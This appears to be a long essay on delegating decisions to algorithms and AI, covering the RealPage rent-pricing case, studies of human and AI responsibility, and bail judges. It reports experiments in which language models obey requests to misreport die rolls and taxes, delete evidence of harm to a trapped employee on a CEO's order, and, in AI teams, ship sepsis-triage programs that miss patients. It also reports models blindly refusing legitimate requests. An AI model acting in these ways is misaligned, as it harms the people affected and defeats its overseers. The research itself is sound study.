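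In August 2024 the federal government and eight states sued RealPage, which had described the goal of its software plainly. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Sues RealPage for Algorithmic Pricing Scheme that Harms Millions* quotes the company as promoting its products for "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". JURIST's *US DOJ sues landlords over rent price-fixing algorithms* (2025) quotes the company's offer to curb landlords' "instincts to respond to down-market conditions", meaning their tendency to cut rents sharply. In the terms used for the bank, a landlord who adopts the software is a goal-setter, and so is RealPage, because it designed the software's objective. The software is the executor, the property manager who accepts or rejects each recommended rent is the reviewer, and the renter bears the loss.

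Landlords supplied information that competitors normally keep from one another. According to Nguyen (2026) in *Court Sides with Attorney General Rayfield*, this included the rents they charged, the discounts they offered and the apartments about to become vacant. Models then estimated how likely people were to apply for an apartment or renew a lease, and the software used these estimates to recommend a rent.

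The economic objection is to the pooling. A landlord who cuts the rent wins tenants from the building across the street, and competition depends on landlords' willingness to do this. Much of that gain is the other landlord's loss, so an algorithm that looks for the best prices for a whole group of landlords will recommend higher rents than each would choose alone. The group's share of the market also matters, since it cannot hold rents up if renters can easily go elsewhere. ProPublica found that in one Seattle neighbourhood, ten managers, all using RealPage's pricing software, oversaw 70% of the apartments in multi-unit buildings.

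The government alleged that RealPage also made it hard to depart from the recommendations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes "guardrails", rules that overrode the model and tended to push rents up. The complaint said that RealPage pressed customers to turn on automatic acceptance and had advisers monitor whether they followed the software's prices. A manager who wanted to reject a price had to give a business reason separately for each floor plan.

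A landlord who phones rivals to agree on a rent would almost certainly know that this is price-fixing, whereas one who subscribes to pricing software asks only for more revenue and so has the kind of deniability that the dial provided. But the government alleged that the participants knew what they were doing. Its complaint quotes a landlord who liked the product because it used other subscribers' data, and who added, "That's classic price fixing". Like the participants who studied Engelmann's table, this landlord seems to have understood the mechanism without being put off by it, though a single remark chosen by the plaintiffs cannot show how common that attitude was. The complaint also alleged that competing landlords discussed pricing strategies at meetings RealPage held for its users, which did not require the algorithm.

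The case therefore cannot show that a bare revenue goal caused the alleged misconduct, because there is no comparable group of landlords who had to write out their methods. Köbis and colleagues cite it as an example of an algorithm that "engaged in unlawful price-fixing", but their source is the announcement of the lawsuit. Some experimental evidence suggests that a shared adviser can be enough to coordinate sellers. In *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025), people played sellers in a market game and settled around a biased algorithmic recommendation although they could not communicate. They played the game only once, over several rounds and with a known end, so the setting was very different from a rental market.

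If the allegations are right, landlords gained the extra rent and RealPage gained customers. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimated that coordination cost renters in affected apartments an average of $70 a month, or 4% of their rent, and $3.8 billion in total in 2023. The Council, which advised the same administration that had brought the lawsuit, compared modelled rents under coordination with modelled rents under independent pricing. It relied on earlier Wharton School research that had found evidence of coordination, and assumed that the rents actually charged reflected it, so the estimate is not separate proof that coordination took place. The estimate may be too low, because landlords without the software can also charge more when their competitors do. RealPage insists that its data historically pushed rents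 lower, according to The Real Deal's *RealPage settles antitrust lawsuit with DOJ* (2025).

RealPage and the federal government agreed to settle in November 2025. With limited exceptions, the company may no longer use competitors' private data when it calculates a rent, and private data used to train its models must be at least a year old and not come from active leases. It may not obstruct landlords who want to override a price. Each landlord must set the conditions for automatic acceptance individually, and any limits on price changes must restrict increases and decreases equally. None of these terms prevents a landlord from asking for the most profitable rent, but the acceptance rule requires landlords to specify more of what they want, which is a small step from setting a goal towards writing rules. In National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software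 Steering Suit*, a lawyer for the company denies any wrongdoing. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported in May that the court had approved the deal, although its summary describes the approval as preliminary.

Several states are still suing RealPage, which argued that the federal settlement had left their claims without a purpose. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that the states urged the court to reject that argument. The court refused to dismiss the case, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2 October 2026). Nine states remain in it. The ruling lets them try to prove their allegations but does not decide whether those allegations are true. Two of the landlords they sued, Greystar and LivCor, have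 settled with Illinois, LivCor as part of a $7 million agreement with a group of states. In the District of Columbia's separate case, a judge has cancelled a jury trial set for March 2027, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

Renters brought the largest claims, in class actions against RealPage and about 50 landlords. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that a federal court in Tennessee has approved the settlements. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, lists the fund at $359,925,000 and states that the settling defendants deny wrongdoing. The fund covers people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software at any time between October 2018 and November 2025. It is less than a tenth of the Council's estimate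 of renters' losses in 2023 alone. If that estimate is even roughly right, landlords as a group could have foreseen the full settlement and still expected a net gain.

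## What AI systems do with the goal they are given

A request for misconduct does no harm until somebody carries it out. To get applicants' incomes overstated, the bank manager needs a loan officer willing to do it, and an officer who refuses protects both the borrowers and the bank. Köbis and colleagues measured how often people refuse such requests and gave the same instructions to language models.

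### Requests to cheat

In the first experiment, 390 people each wrote two sets of instructions, in ordinary sentences, for reporting ten die rolls on their behalf. One set was for a human and the other for a chatbot. Another 975 people carried out the instructions. They could earn a bonus of up to 50 cents for reporting what the writer hoped for, so refusing to cheat cost them money. Nobody told them whether the instructions were written for a person or a chatbot.

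People and models almost always reported die rolls honestly when the instructions asked for honesty. When the writer of the instructions wanted every roll reported as a six, people complied about 40% of the time. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 79% of the time.

In the second experiment, cheating reduced the amount a charity received. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their earnings for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross, which most of them supported. When told to declare nothing, human executors complied 26% of the time and the models 61%. The gap came from partial declarations, which people made in 39% of cases and the models in 4%. People and models declared the full income equally often, in 35% of cases. A loan officer told to overstate every applicant's income might likewise overstate only a few, and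 only slightly. That would reduce the harm, but the manager might never learn that the officer objected.

Those who wrote the requests asked for similar levels of honesty from machines and people. In the die-roll task, they did not detectably ask machines for more cheating than they asked of people. In the tax task, they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income on average and people to declare 85.0%. Most of the extra dishonesty therefore came from how the requests were carried out. Given the same requests, models cheated fully more than twice as often as people in both tasks.

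The human figures may not apply to a workplace, because the executors did not know the people instructing them and did not risk being fired for refusing or prosecuted for complying.

### Warnings and prohibitions

Köbis and colleagues also tested whether a warning would make the models more honest. They tried a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, a specific reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a prohibition on misreporting die rolls. They placed each warning either in the system prompt, which holds a company's standing instructions and is hidden from users, or at the end of the user's message.

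GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, became mostly honest under all six arrangements. For the other three, full cheating remained the most common response unless the prohibition came at the end of the user's message. This placement also worked best in the tax task, where milder warnings in the user's message made every model except Llama mostly honest. The specific reminder had no detectable effect in the tax task when it was in the system prompt.

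The person writing such a prohibition has to foresee the particular misconduct, and a manager who wants incomes overstated will not forbid it herself. Her employer or the software's developer could add the prohibition automatically, but they have little reason to unless they expect to lose more from the fraud than they gain.

A manager can also look for a more compliant executor. In a supplementary experiment, people who chose an executor after seeing its past die-roll reports preferred dishonest ones, and they picked fully dishonest machines more readily than fully dishonest people. One model's refusal therefore gives borrowers little protection if the manager can easily switch to another.

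### Newer models

These four models date from 2023 and 2024. Nobody appears to have repeated the die-roll and tax tasks on models released in 2026, but a different test shows how much later models vary. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) had 16 models monitor staff messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm and told them to obey the chief executive and protect profits. The messages show that an employee has found evidence of fraud, has gone to meet the chief executive in the basement and is now trapped there, bleeding. The chief executive then orders the model to delete everything the employee wrote that day.

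In January 2026, Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times on each of 16 models, and they deleted messages in 105 of the 160 runs. Seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, did so every time. Four never did, and one of them, GPT-5.2, tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs. Newer models did not always refuse, as Gemini 3 Pro complied in nine of its ten runs.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused all ten times, although it had complied with 98% of the requests to fake die rolls. The two tests differ in many ways, but the most likely explanation is that a bleeding employee suggests a serious crime and a false die roll does not. An approval target of 70% does not suggest any crime. Rivasseau's results also come from a single extreme scenario with no human comparison group, and developers have since released newer models.

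Refusal rates depend heavily on the requests used in a test. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, models complied with only 21% of requests. Compliance ranged from 8% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, to 38% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-32B.

More refusal is not always better for the people affected. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, 2026) tested 18 model configurations on requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority or open to justified exceptions. The models routinely refused. In 57.5% of cases they engaged with the argument against the rule but declined to help regardless. A good loan officer would refuse to falsify an income but might make an exception for a borrower shut out by a badly written rule. A system that refuses whenever a request mentions breaking a rule would refuse in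 both cases.

### Taking risks for a partner

When the manager's target is lawful, how much risk the system takes matters more to borrowers than whether it refuses to commit crimes. Researchers have studied a simple form of this question with the stag hunt, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to hunt a stag, which takes both of them, or a hare, which either can catch alone. The table gives the first player's payoff, then the second's.

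| First player's choice | Second player picks stag | Second player picks hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 9, 9 | 1, 8 |
| Hare | 8, 1 | 8, 8 |

A player who picks hare gets 8 whatever the other player does. If the other player picks stag with probability p, a player who picks stag gets 9p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 8p, on average. That exceeds 8 only when p is above 7/8, so picking stag makes sense only for someone who is very confident that the other player will pick it too.

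In *The Role of Responsibility in Strategic Risk-Taking*, Charness and Jackson (2007) compared how people played for themselves with how they played when their choice also determined a partner's payoff. Two-thirds showed no apparent difference, but almost 90% of the remaining third played more safely for the pair. Figures in the later replication by DeAngelo and colleagues imply that the share choosing stag, the riskier option, fell from about 61% to about 44%. The decision-maker and partner received the same payoff, so the gain-share model predicts no change.

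The extra caution could come from concern for the partner or from a guess about the opposing pair, since a player who expects that pair's decision-maker to turn cautious has good reason to pick hare too. *The Social Costs of Responsibility* (Humphrey and Renner, 2011) used lotteries, where there is no opponent to predict, and found no evidence that responsibility changed people's attitude to risk. In the financial experiments pooled by Batteux and colleagues, people choosing among gains were more cautious for themselves than for others, the opposite of the stag-hunt result. Human caution in this one game is therefore a poor general standard for judging machines.

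DeAngelo and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, play each other in 500 sessions of 15 rounds each. When playing for itself, the model picked stag, the riskier choice, 61% of the time, just as people had. When its prompt said it was also playing for a partner, that rose to 76%. The model seemed to take more risk on a partner's behalf, whereas people had taken less.

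However, stag was a fairly safe choice when the model played against a copy of itself. The two copies failed to match in only 4% of rounds when playing for themselves and 2% when playing for a pair. The reported outcomes imply averages of 8.44 points a round in the first case and 8.68 in the second, both better than the 8 that hare guarantees. The copies settled on one choice early and kept to it, so the 15,000 decisions in each condition are closer to 500 independent observations. The gap of 15 percentage points between the conditions is still unlikely to be chance, but the paper's statistical tests make it look more certain than it is.

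The larger problem is that the model's choices changed easily. DeAngelo and colleagues renamed the options "A" and "B" without changing the payoffs, and separately told the model what sort of person it was.

| Change to the prompt | Stag when playing for itself | Stag when playing for a pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 76% |
| Options renamed | 1% | 3% |
| "Competitive" | 18% | 89% |
| Man | 79% | 56% |
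| Woman | 63% | 18% |
| 75 years old | 74% | 43% |
| Extroverted | 100% | 88% |
| Introverted | 13% | 4% |

With neutral names, the model almost never took the risk, perhaps because its training data contained many discussions of stag hunts and few of this game under other names. Five of the seven personas made the model more cautious when choosing for a pair than for itself, as people were. A 25-year-old persona made no significant difference, and only the competitive persona preserved the original pattern. The model also misjudged the odds against an opponent that chose at random. It picked stag more than a third of the time, although stag was worth 5 on average and hare 8.

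These results suggest that whoever writes a system's prompt may be unknowingly influencing how much risk it takes. A bank that described its lending system as "competitive" could get riskier loans that nobody had asked for. The results cannot show that AI systems in general are reckless with other people's money. DeAngelo and colleagues tested only one model, and larger or newer ones may be less affected by a prompt's wording.

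### AI agents that share a decision

When several AI agents share a task, their joint decision can be riskier than some of them would have made alone. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had 800 agents running on Llama 3.3 play a foraging game that 764 people had also played. Players chose one of nine locations, and those with higher rewards carried a greater risk of capture by a predator. They played alone first and then in pairs. Each pair foraged at the midpoint of its members' choices and shared the result equally. Prompts made the agents risk-averse, neutral or bold.

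Partners moved towards each other among both people and agents. Among people the bolder partner moved further, whereas among agents the more cautious one did. Risk-averse agents playing alone were captured in about 15% of rounds, but pairs of one risk-averse and one bold agent were captured in 42%. Each member of these mixed pairs earned an average reward of 15.9 a round, compared with 7.7 for a risk-averse agent alone. Moving towards the bold partner therefore raised the risk-averse agent's reward, but it would have been the wrong decision for someone who cared mainly about avoiding capture.

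After each round, the players divided the credit for a success or the blame for a capture. On a scale from 0 to 1, people took 0.08 more credit than blame, and the agents took 0.03 more. Both assigned more responsibility to whoever had taken the greater risk. After a capture, this link grew stronger among people but weaker among the agents. The way the agents divided responsibility also barely predicted how far they had compromised, so a company that asks its agents who caused a loss may get a misleading answer. Okada and colleagues tested only one model, and its behaviour could depend on the personas.

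Larger teams of agents can neglect a danger that a single agent would have dealt with. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one AI agent with a team of nine, made up of a project manager and eight coders running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient.

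No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach the safety target would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. By setting incompatible goals, the goal-setter left the executor to decide how many missed cases were worth the savings.

Teams of AI agents behaved very differently from single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's, or about 16 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. In a second task, where a limit on misinformation in a news recommender conflicted with a target for views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.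 Testing a single agent therefore does not show how a team of the same agents will behave, and neither does testing the team on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Coders in a team kept to their own modules and were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it missed patients, or to fix it when they did notice. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the average gap. A language model coded the behaviours from transcripts with access to each run's outcome, which could have biased the coding, although it had to support each finding with a quotation. In the recommender task, the behaviours explained much less.

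Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Naming one coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole program and free to change any part of it, worked better. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the project manager. It brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents, but with Opus 4.6 the recommender teams still fell 8 points short. In another task, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically doubtful requests such as predatory lending. With Claude Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead raised the proposals' ethical rating above that of a single agent's proposals. All the models in the study were Anthropic's.

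Like the safety lead, who had responsibility and authority but nothing to lose, AI systems have nothing to lose in most tests. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to code the published descriptions of 522 prominent AI benchmarks, or standard tests. Only 22 of them, about 4%, were coded as imposing consequences on the tested actor within the task, such as a penalty or a budget that it can use up. The benchmark's own score did not count as a consequence. Because the count covers only consequences for the tested actor, it does not show how many benchmarks include losses for others, such as borrowers who default on loans.

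### Choosing an AI system's attitude to risk

A bank that lets an AI system choose among lending strategies has to decide how cautious the system should be. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) explain in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* why comparing average returns is not enough to decide this. They compare two bets on a coin toss. The first wins 10 or loses 1, and the second wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both are worth 4.5 on average, but most people would much rather take the first. Such preferences differ from person to person, so a system needs to know its user's attitude to risk as well as the probabilities and how much the user values each outcome.

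Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to design a system's attitude to risk. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude, while an off-the-shelf tool has one that its developer sets, or at least keeps within narrow limits. The proxy suits choices whose results fall on the user, such as whether to gamble on getting a table at a popular restaurant or book a duller one. It suits the bank manager less well, because borrowers and depositors bear most of the losses.

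Her attitude is also hard to learn from her decisions. Suppose she has repeatedly chosen the aggressive goal from the earlier example, which loses 1 on average, over a careful one that yields a sure 4. A system that assumed she was choosing based on the total would infer that she loves extreme gambles. But she may be cautious and have chosen that goal because she would bear none of the possible loss. If the system copied her apparent preference, her bonus would affect decisions that she never sees.

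Copying the bank's attitude to risk would not solve the problem either. If 50,000 borrowers each have an independent 4% chance of default, the bank can expect 2,000 defaults, and the actual number will usually be within about 90 of that. Even a very risk-averse bank would see little uncertainty in that total and could price the loans to cover the losses. The risk does not average out for a borrower, who may lose a car and a credit record. Real defaults are not fully independent, because a recession causes many at once, but depositors are also most exposed during a recession.

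The system could instead adopt the attitude to risk of the people exposed to the loss, but their attitudes differ. A borrower who needs a car to keep his job may gladly accept a 4% chance of default, and a system that refused him for his own protection would be too cautious. Depositors gain little from extra lending and would probably want less of it. A reasonable division would let borrowers decide about risks they understand and take for their own benefit, and would set limits, which the manager could not loosen, on the risks to others. One such limit is a cap on the predicted default rate, which would be easier to check than an instruction to "be careful", especially if models respond to wording as erratically as GPT-4o-mini did.

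Developers could build in such limits, as proposed in the off-the-shelf model, but they also earn money by selling to the manager's bank. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that a reckless system can expose its developer to legal and reputational damage. Developers will decide how cautious to make the system based partly on how much of this damage they expect.

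## Who is blamed when a human-AI decision goes wrong

Fear of blame can restrain a manager who has no money at stake. In the earlier example, the bank would dismiss the manager after a large loss, and she chose the careful target only if her job was worth more than 5 to her. Suppose the bank would dismiss her only half the time after such a loss if an AI system had made the loans. Her job would then have to be worth more than 10 for her to choose the careful target. Delegating to AI would reduce her share of the loss without any change to her contract.

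If people don't blame the manager, they may blame no one, or someone with less control over the outcome, such as the clerk who signed the offers. Philosophers call the first case a responsibility gap, and the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the second a moral crumple zone.

### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

A responsibility gap exists when it is unclear who should answer for an AI system's decisions. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004, and Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci returned to it in 2021. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, write that the gap can arise because AI systems are opaque, complex and unpredictable.

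Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, take three conditions for responsibility from the philosophical literature. The agent must have caused the outcome, been free to choose, and been able to consider the consequences. Some philosophers add that the agent must be able to suffer from blame. A lending system meets only the first condition. The people around it may not meet all the conditions either, because the manager never saw the applications, the developer did not know what target the bank would set, and the clerk could not tell why the system favoured one applicant over another. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, describe this as a problem of "many hands", in which so many people shape an AI system that it is hard to trace a decision back to any of them.

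One reply is that people can be responsible for a harm without foreseeing its details. The manager knew she was handing thousands of decisions to a system she did not understand, and she could have tested it first or set a lower target. A bank can name an executive in advance who is responsible for every loan the system makes. Courts have had little trouble finding someone to punish when lawyers rely on AI. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) reports fines of $1,000 to $15,000.

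This reply shows that someone can always be held responsible, but not that this is always fair. Fining a lawyer for a false citation seems reasonable because the lawyer can look it up before filing, but a clerk may have no comparable way to find out that a loan is bad. The reply is therefore most convincing for goal-setters, who chose to delegate and chose the target, and least convincing for reviewers with little time, information or authority.

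Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human, such as a reviewer, takes the blame for a system that he or she barely controlled. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. A gap in responsibility can turn into a crumple zone. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) cites the philosopher John Danaher's argument that people look for a culprit to punish whenever they see harm. Danaher warns that, since a machine is a poor target for punishment, they may pick a scapegoat.

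### Punishing people who used AI

Feier and colleagues tested whether delegating to a machine protects people from punishment. At a German university, 149 participants each tried to solve ten logic puzzles. They then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's bonus. For about half, the delegate was another person, and for the rest it was an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. The experimenters drew one of the ten answers at random and paid the bonus only if it was correct. The participant whose bonus was at stake could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to €4, and set an amount in advance for each possible case.

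| Case | Human delegate available | Algorithm available |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer, correct | €2.03 | €2.38 |
| Delegate's answer, correct | €2.09 | €2.70 |
| Own answer, wrong | €0.73 | €0.85 |
| Delegate's answer, wrong | €0.83 | €1.30 |

People received a reward on average in every case, so "punishment" here means a smaller reward. After a wrong answer, people who had delegated to the algorithm received €0.44 more than people who had relied on themselves (p = 0.041). Delegating to a person made no detectable difference. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may protect delegators better than people do, but do not report a direct test of that comparison. Their figures imply a p-value of about 0.2 for such a test, which is weak evidence. Participants did not seem to expect this protection. When they could delegate to the algorithm, 56% did so, compared with 46% when they could delegate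 to a person, a difference that could be due to chance. The main predictor of delegating was how many puzzles people thought they had got wrong.

In contrast, an earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl, two of the same researchers, suggests that delegating to a machine can itself look careless. According to Kirchkamp and Strobel, outside observers rewarded people more for delegating to a human than to a computer, whatever the outcome.

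Leib and colleagues studied a weaker form of AI involvement, in which a person gets advice and then decides. Decision-makers could keep 100 points for themselves, or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Some first read advice to be selfish or generous, written by GPT-4 or by a person. Then 633 Americans each received 70 points and could spend up to 20 of them to punish a decision-maker, who lost three points for every point spent.

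Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points on punishing people who had been selfish without advice. This fell to 4.33 points when the person had followed selfish advice from the AI and 4.35 when the advice came from a human. It rose to 6.03 when the person had ignored generous advice from the AI and 6.21 when they had ignored it from a human. Selfish advice therefore reduced punishment by about a fifth, whether it came from the AI or a human. The experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a one-point difference between the two sources, so this is better evidence of similar treatment than a null result from a small sample. Evaluators rated people who followed selfish AI advice as slightly more responsible than those who followed selfish human advice, but did not punish them more.

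Evaluators also punished generous decision-makers a little more when they had gone against selfish advice, which suggests that following advice offers some protection from punishment, whatever the advice is.

### Feeling less responsible

A manager may care how she sees herself as well as how others see her. Hüholt and Szech examined this in two experiments with more than 5,600 people. Participants chose between a $5 donation for a mosquito net, which protects one child from malaria, and a $7 donation for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Some could instead delegate the choice to another participant, and others to an AI. Those who delegated would never learn the outcome.

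In the first experiment, which had 800 participants, mostly students, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to a person. In the second, which used broader German and American samples, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.3% to a person. People who delegated said they felt less responsible, especially if they delegated to an AI. However, people who felt less responsible to begin with may have been more willing to delegate.

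The second experiment also varied whether the donation was real. Real stakes raised delegation to the AI from 25.9% to 29.7% but lowered delegation to a person from 20.7% to 15.9%. Participants who could delegate to the AI also rated its moral decision-making higher when the stakes were real, at an average of 2.81 out of 5 compared with 2.63 when they were hypothetical. Participants who could delegate only to a person rated AI 2.47 either way. Hüholt and Szech interpret this as self-serving belief, in which people who want to avoid a hard choice persuade themselves that the AI will make it well. Participants did not know that the AI was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves.

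The reasons people gave only partly fit this interpretation. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said it would make a better decision, and 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, 4% gave the first reason and 44% gave the second. Out of about 400 people in each group, 13 wanted to give responsibility to the AI and 12 wanted to give it to a person. The extra delegation to AI therefore came from people who gave other reasons. They may have been deceiving themselves, as Hüholt and Szech suggest, or they may have had more faith in an AI than in a random stranger. The shift in ratings supports the self-deception explanation, but it is small.

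Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* reports donation experiments in which people divided $10 between themselves and a stranger and could involve ChatGPT in the transfer. Nobody could profit from delegating, and it made the experiment much longer, but about 35% still involved ChatGPT, and they gave the stranger significantly less. The people who used it most had more generous dispositions, so they should feel worse about being selfish. This counts against the possibility that people who already planned to be selfish were keener to use ChatGPT, which would explain the result without any change in responsibility.

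Kirchkamp and Strobel found less difference between human and machine partners. In their experiment with 399 people in Jena, Germany, decision-makers could choose €10 for everyone, or €12 for themselves and €2 for a recipient. Some people decided alone. Others shared the decision with a person or a computer, and the unequal split went ahead only if both chose it. The computer chose it as often as human participants had.

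Sharing a decision reduced people's sense of responsibility for the outcome about equally whether their partner was a computer or a person. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who decided alone felt 14 points more responsible than those with a human partner and about 16 points more than those with a computer. The 2-point difference between the two kinds of partner is well within chance, and guilt differed by only 1 point between them. People with a computer partner did feel 19 points more responsible than those with a human partner for the pay of the other player on their side. With a computer partner, that player was a person who got paid but had no say, so the decision-maker had good reason to feel more responsible.

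Klockmann and colleagues studied people who influence an AI system through its training data. Participants made 30 choices about dividing money with a partner. An algorithm learned from those choices and made a 31st, which determined half of both players' pay. Some participants supplied all of the algorithm's training data, while others supplied only a hundredth of it. Those who supplied a hundredth chose more selfishly.

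People who shared the training of an algorithm with others may have chosen more selfishly than sole trainers because their choices had less effect on their own later pay. To test this, Klockmann and colleagues had another group train an algorithm that decided for two strangers. This group's pay did not depend on the algorithm, but they were fully responsible for it, and they chose much as the sole trainers had. A weaker sense of responsibility therefore explains the selfishness better than money does. A bank that trains a lending system on the past decisions of hundreds of loan officers may see a similar effect if the officers know about it, since each can assume that one careless approval will hardly affect the system.

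### Working beside an AI

The clerk's position is different because she works with the AI system but never chose to delegate to it. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this position with 1,801 people. Participants read about a two-member team that processed loan applications. An audit had found the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay, but nothing indicated which member had caused it. Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to divide responsibility between a human employee and a teammate, either another person or an AI system. In some versions, the participant played the employee.

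The employee's share was between 7 and 14 points higher with an AI teammate than with a human one, and usually about 10. In the overlending experiment, for example, participants assigned themselves 59 points when working with an AI and 48 when working with a colleague. The increase was similar for a filing error that only caused overtime and for falsified financial information.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference to perceived autonomy. Participants thought the AI had less freedom to act than a human colleague, so they saw the employee as the one who could have prevented the mistake. Perceived autonomy statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect, while beliefs about the AI's mental abilities did not explain it. The researchers did not preregister the studies, and participants judged imaginary mistakes that had no consequences for anyone.

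The slider also measures only shares of responsibility, not the total. All 100 points go to people when both teammates are human, but only 48 to 66 did when one was an AI, and the rest went to a machine that no one can dismiss or sue. These experiments therefore support both ideas from philosophy. The human received a larger share than she would have with a human teammate, as in a moral crumple zone, but a third to a half of the responsibility went to a machine that could not bear it, which is a small responsibility gap. Participants could not assign any responsibility to the manager who set the lending target or the company that built the system, and might have given them much of the AI's share if they could.

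*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) compared human and AI advisers in bail decisions, and then human and AI decision-makers. In both comparisons, people assigned the humans more responsibility of several kinds.

### Kentucky's bail judges

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from judges. After an arrest in Kentucky, a judge decides within minutes whether the defendant must pay bail to leave jail before trial. A defendant who is released may commit another crime or fail to appear in court, and people may then blame the judge. If a judge jails someone who would have caused no trouble, nobody can tell. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that lenders face the same imbalance, because a bank sees which borrowers default but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. This pushes decision-makers towards harshness, and defendants bear the consequences.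 McKay describes one who spent 83 days in a Kentucky jail because he could not afford bail of $7,500.

In early 2011, judges could already hear whether a points-based checklist rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June, a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate. The ratings did not change. Judges could overrule the recommendation by giving a reason, even one as short as "flight risk".

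Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, analysed about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. Before the law, judges released defendants without money bail in only 32% of cases, while the new recommendation covered about 90%. Among defendants just below the line between moderate and high risk, the recommendation raised the rate of such releases by 30–40%. That estimate accounts for judges who had not used the ratings until the law required it.

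Since the ratings gave judges no new information about most defendants, Albright looks to incentives for an explanation. In a simplified form of Albright's model, a judge compares the expected personal downsides of two choices. For release without money bail, the expected downside is the probability of misconduct multiplied by the blame that would follow. For money bail, it is the probability that the defendant stays in jail multiplied by the downside to the judge of having jailed someone.

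Suppose a defendant has a 10% chance of misconduct, and the judge's blame for it would be 100, so the expected loss from releasing him is 10. If money bail has a 50% chance of keeping him in jail, at a loss to the judge of 16, its expected loss is 8, so the judge requires money bail. If the recommendation lets the judge point to the legislature and reduces the blame to 70, the expected loss from release falls to 7, and the judge releases him even though his risk of misconduct hasn't changed.

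But Albright did not measure blame, and judges may have followed the recommendation for other reasons. They may have deferred to the legislature on how much risk was acceptable, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason. In a shorter abstract, Albright says only that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions". Evidence from elections makes blame a more plausible explanation. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and misconduct before trial hardly changed.

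Less blame may help when a decision-maker is too cautious. In the gain-share model, this happens when a person bears more of the loss than of the gain, as an elected judge may. If Albright is right, the recommendation moved some blame from the judge to the legislature, which had chosen the level of risk and had reason to care about the cost of full jails. A bank manager's approval target could also protect a clerk from blame, but the manager gains from approving too many loans, so the protection would encourage that error.

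### Managers and clerks

Much of the apparent conflict between these experiments arises because they make different comparisons. Some compare a person who used AI with one who acted alone, while others compare an AI with a human in the same role.

| Study | Who judged | AI compared with acting alone | AI compared with a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feier and colleagues | The person affected | Milder after failure | Possibly milder, but weak evidence |
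| Leib and colleagues | Outsiders | For selfish choices, milder after selfish advice and harsher after generous advice | No difference in punishment |
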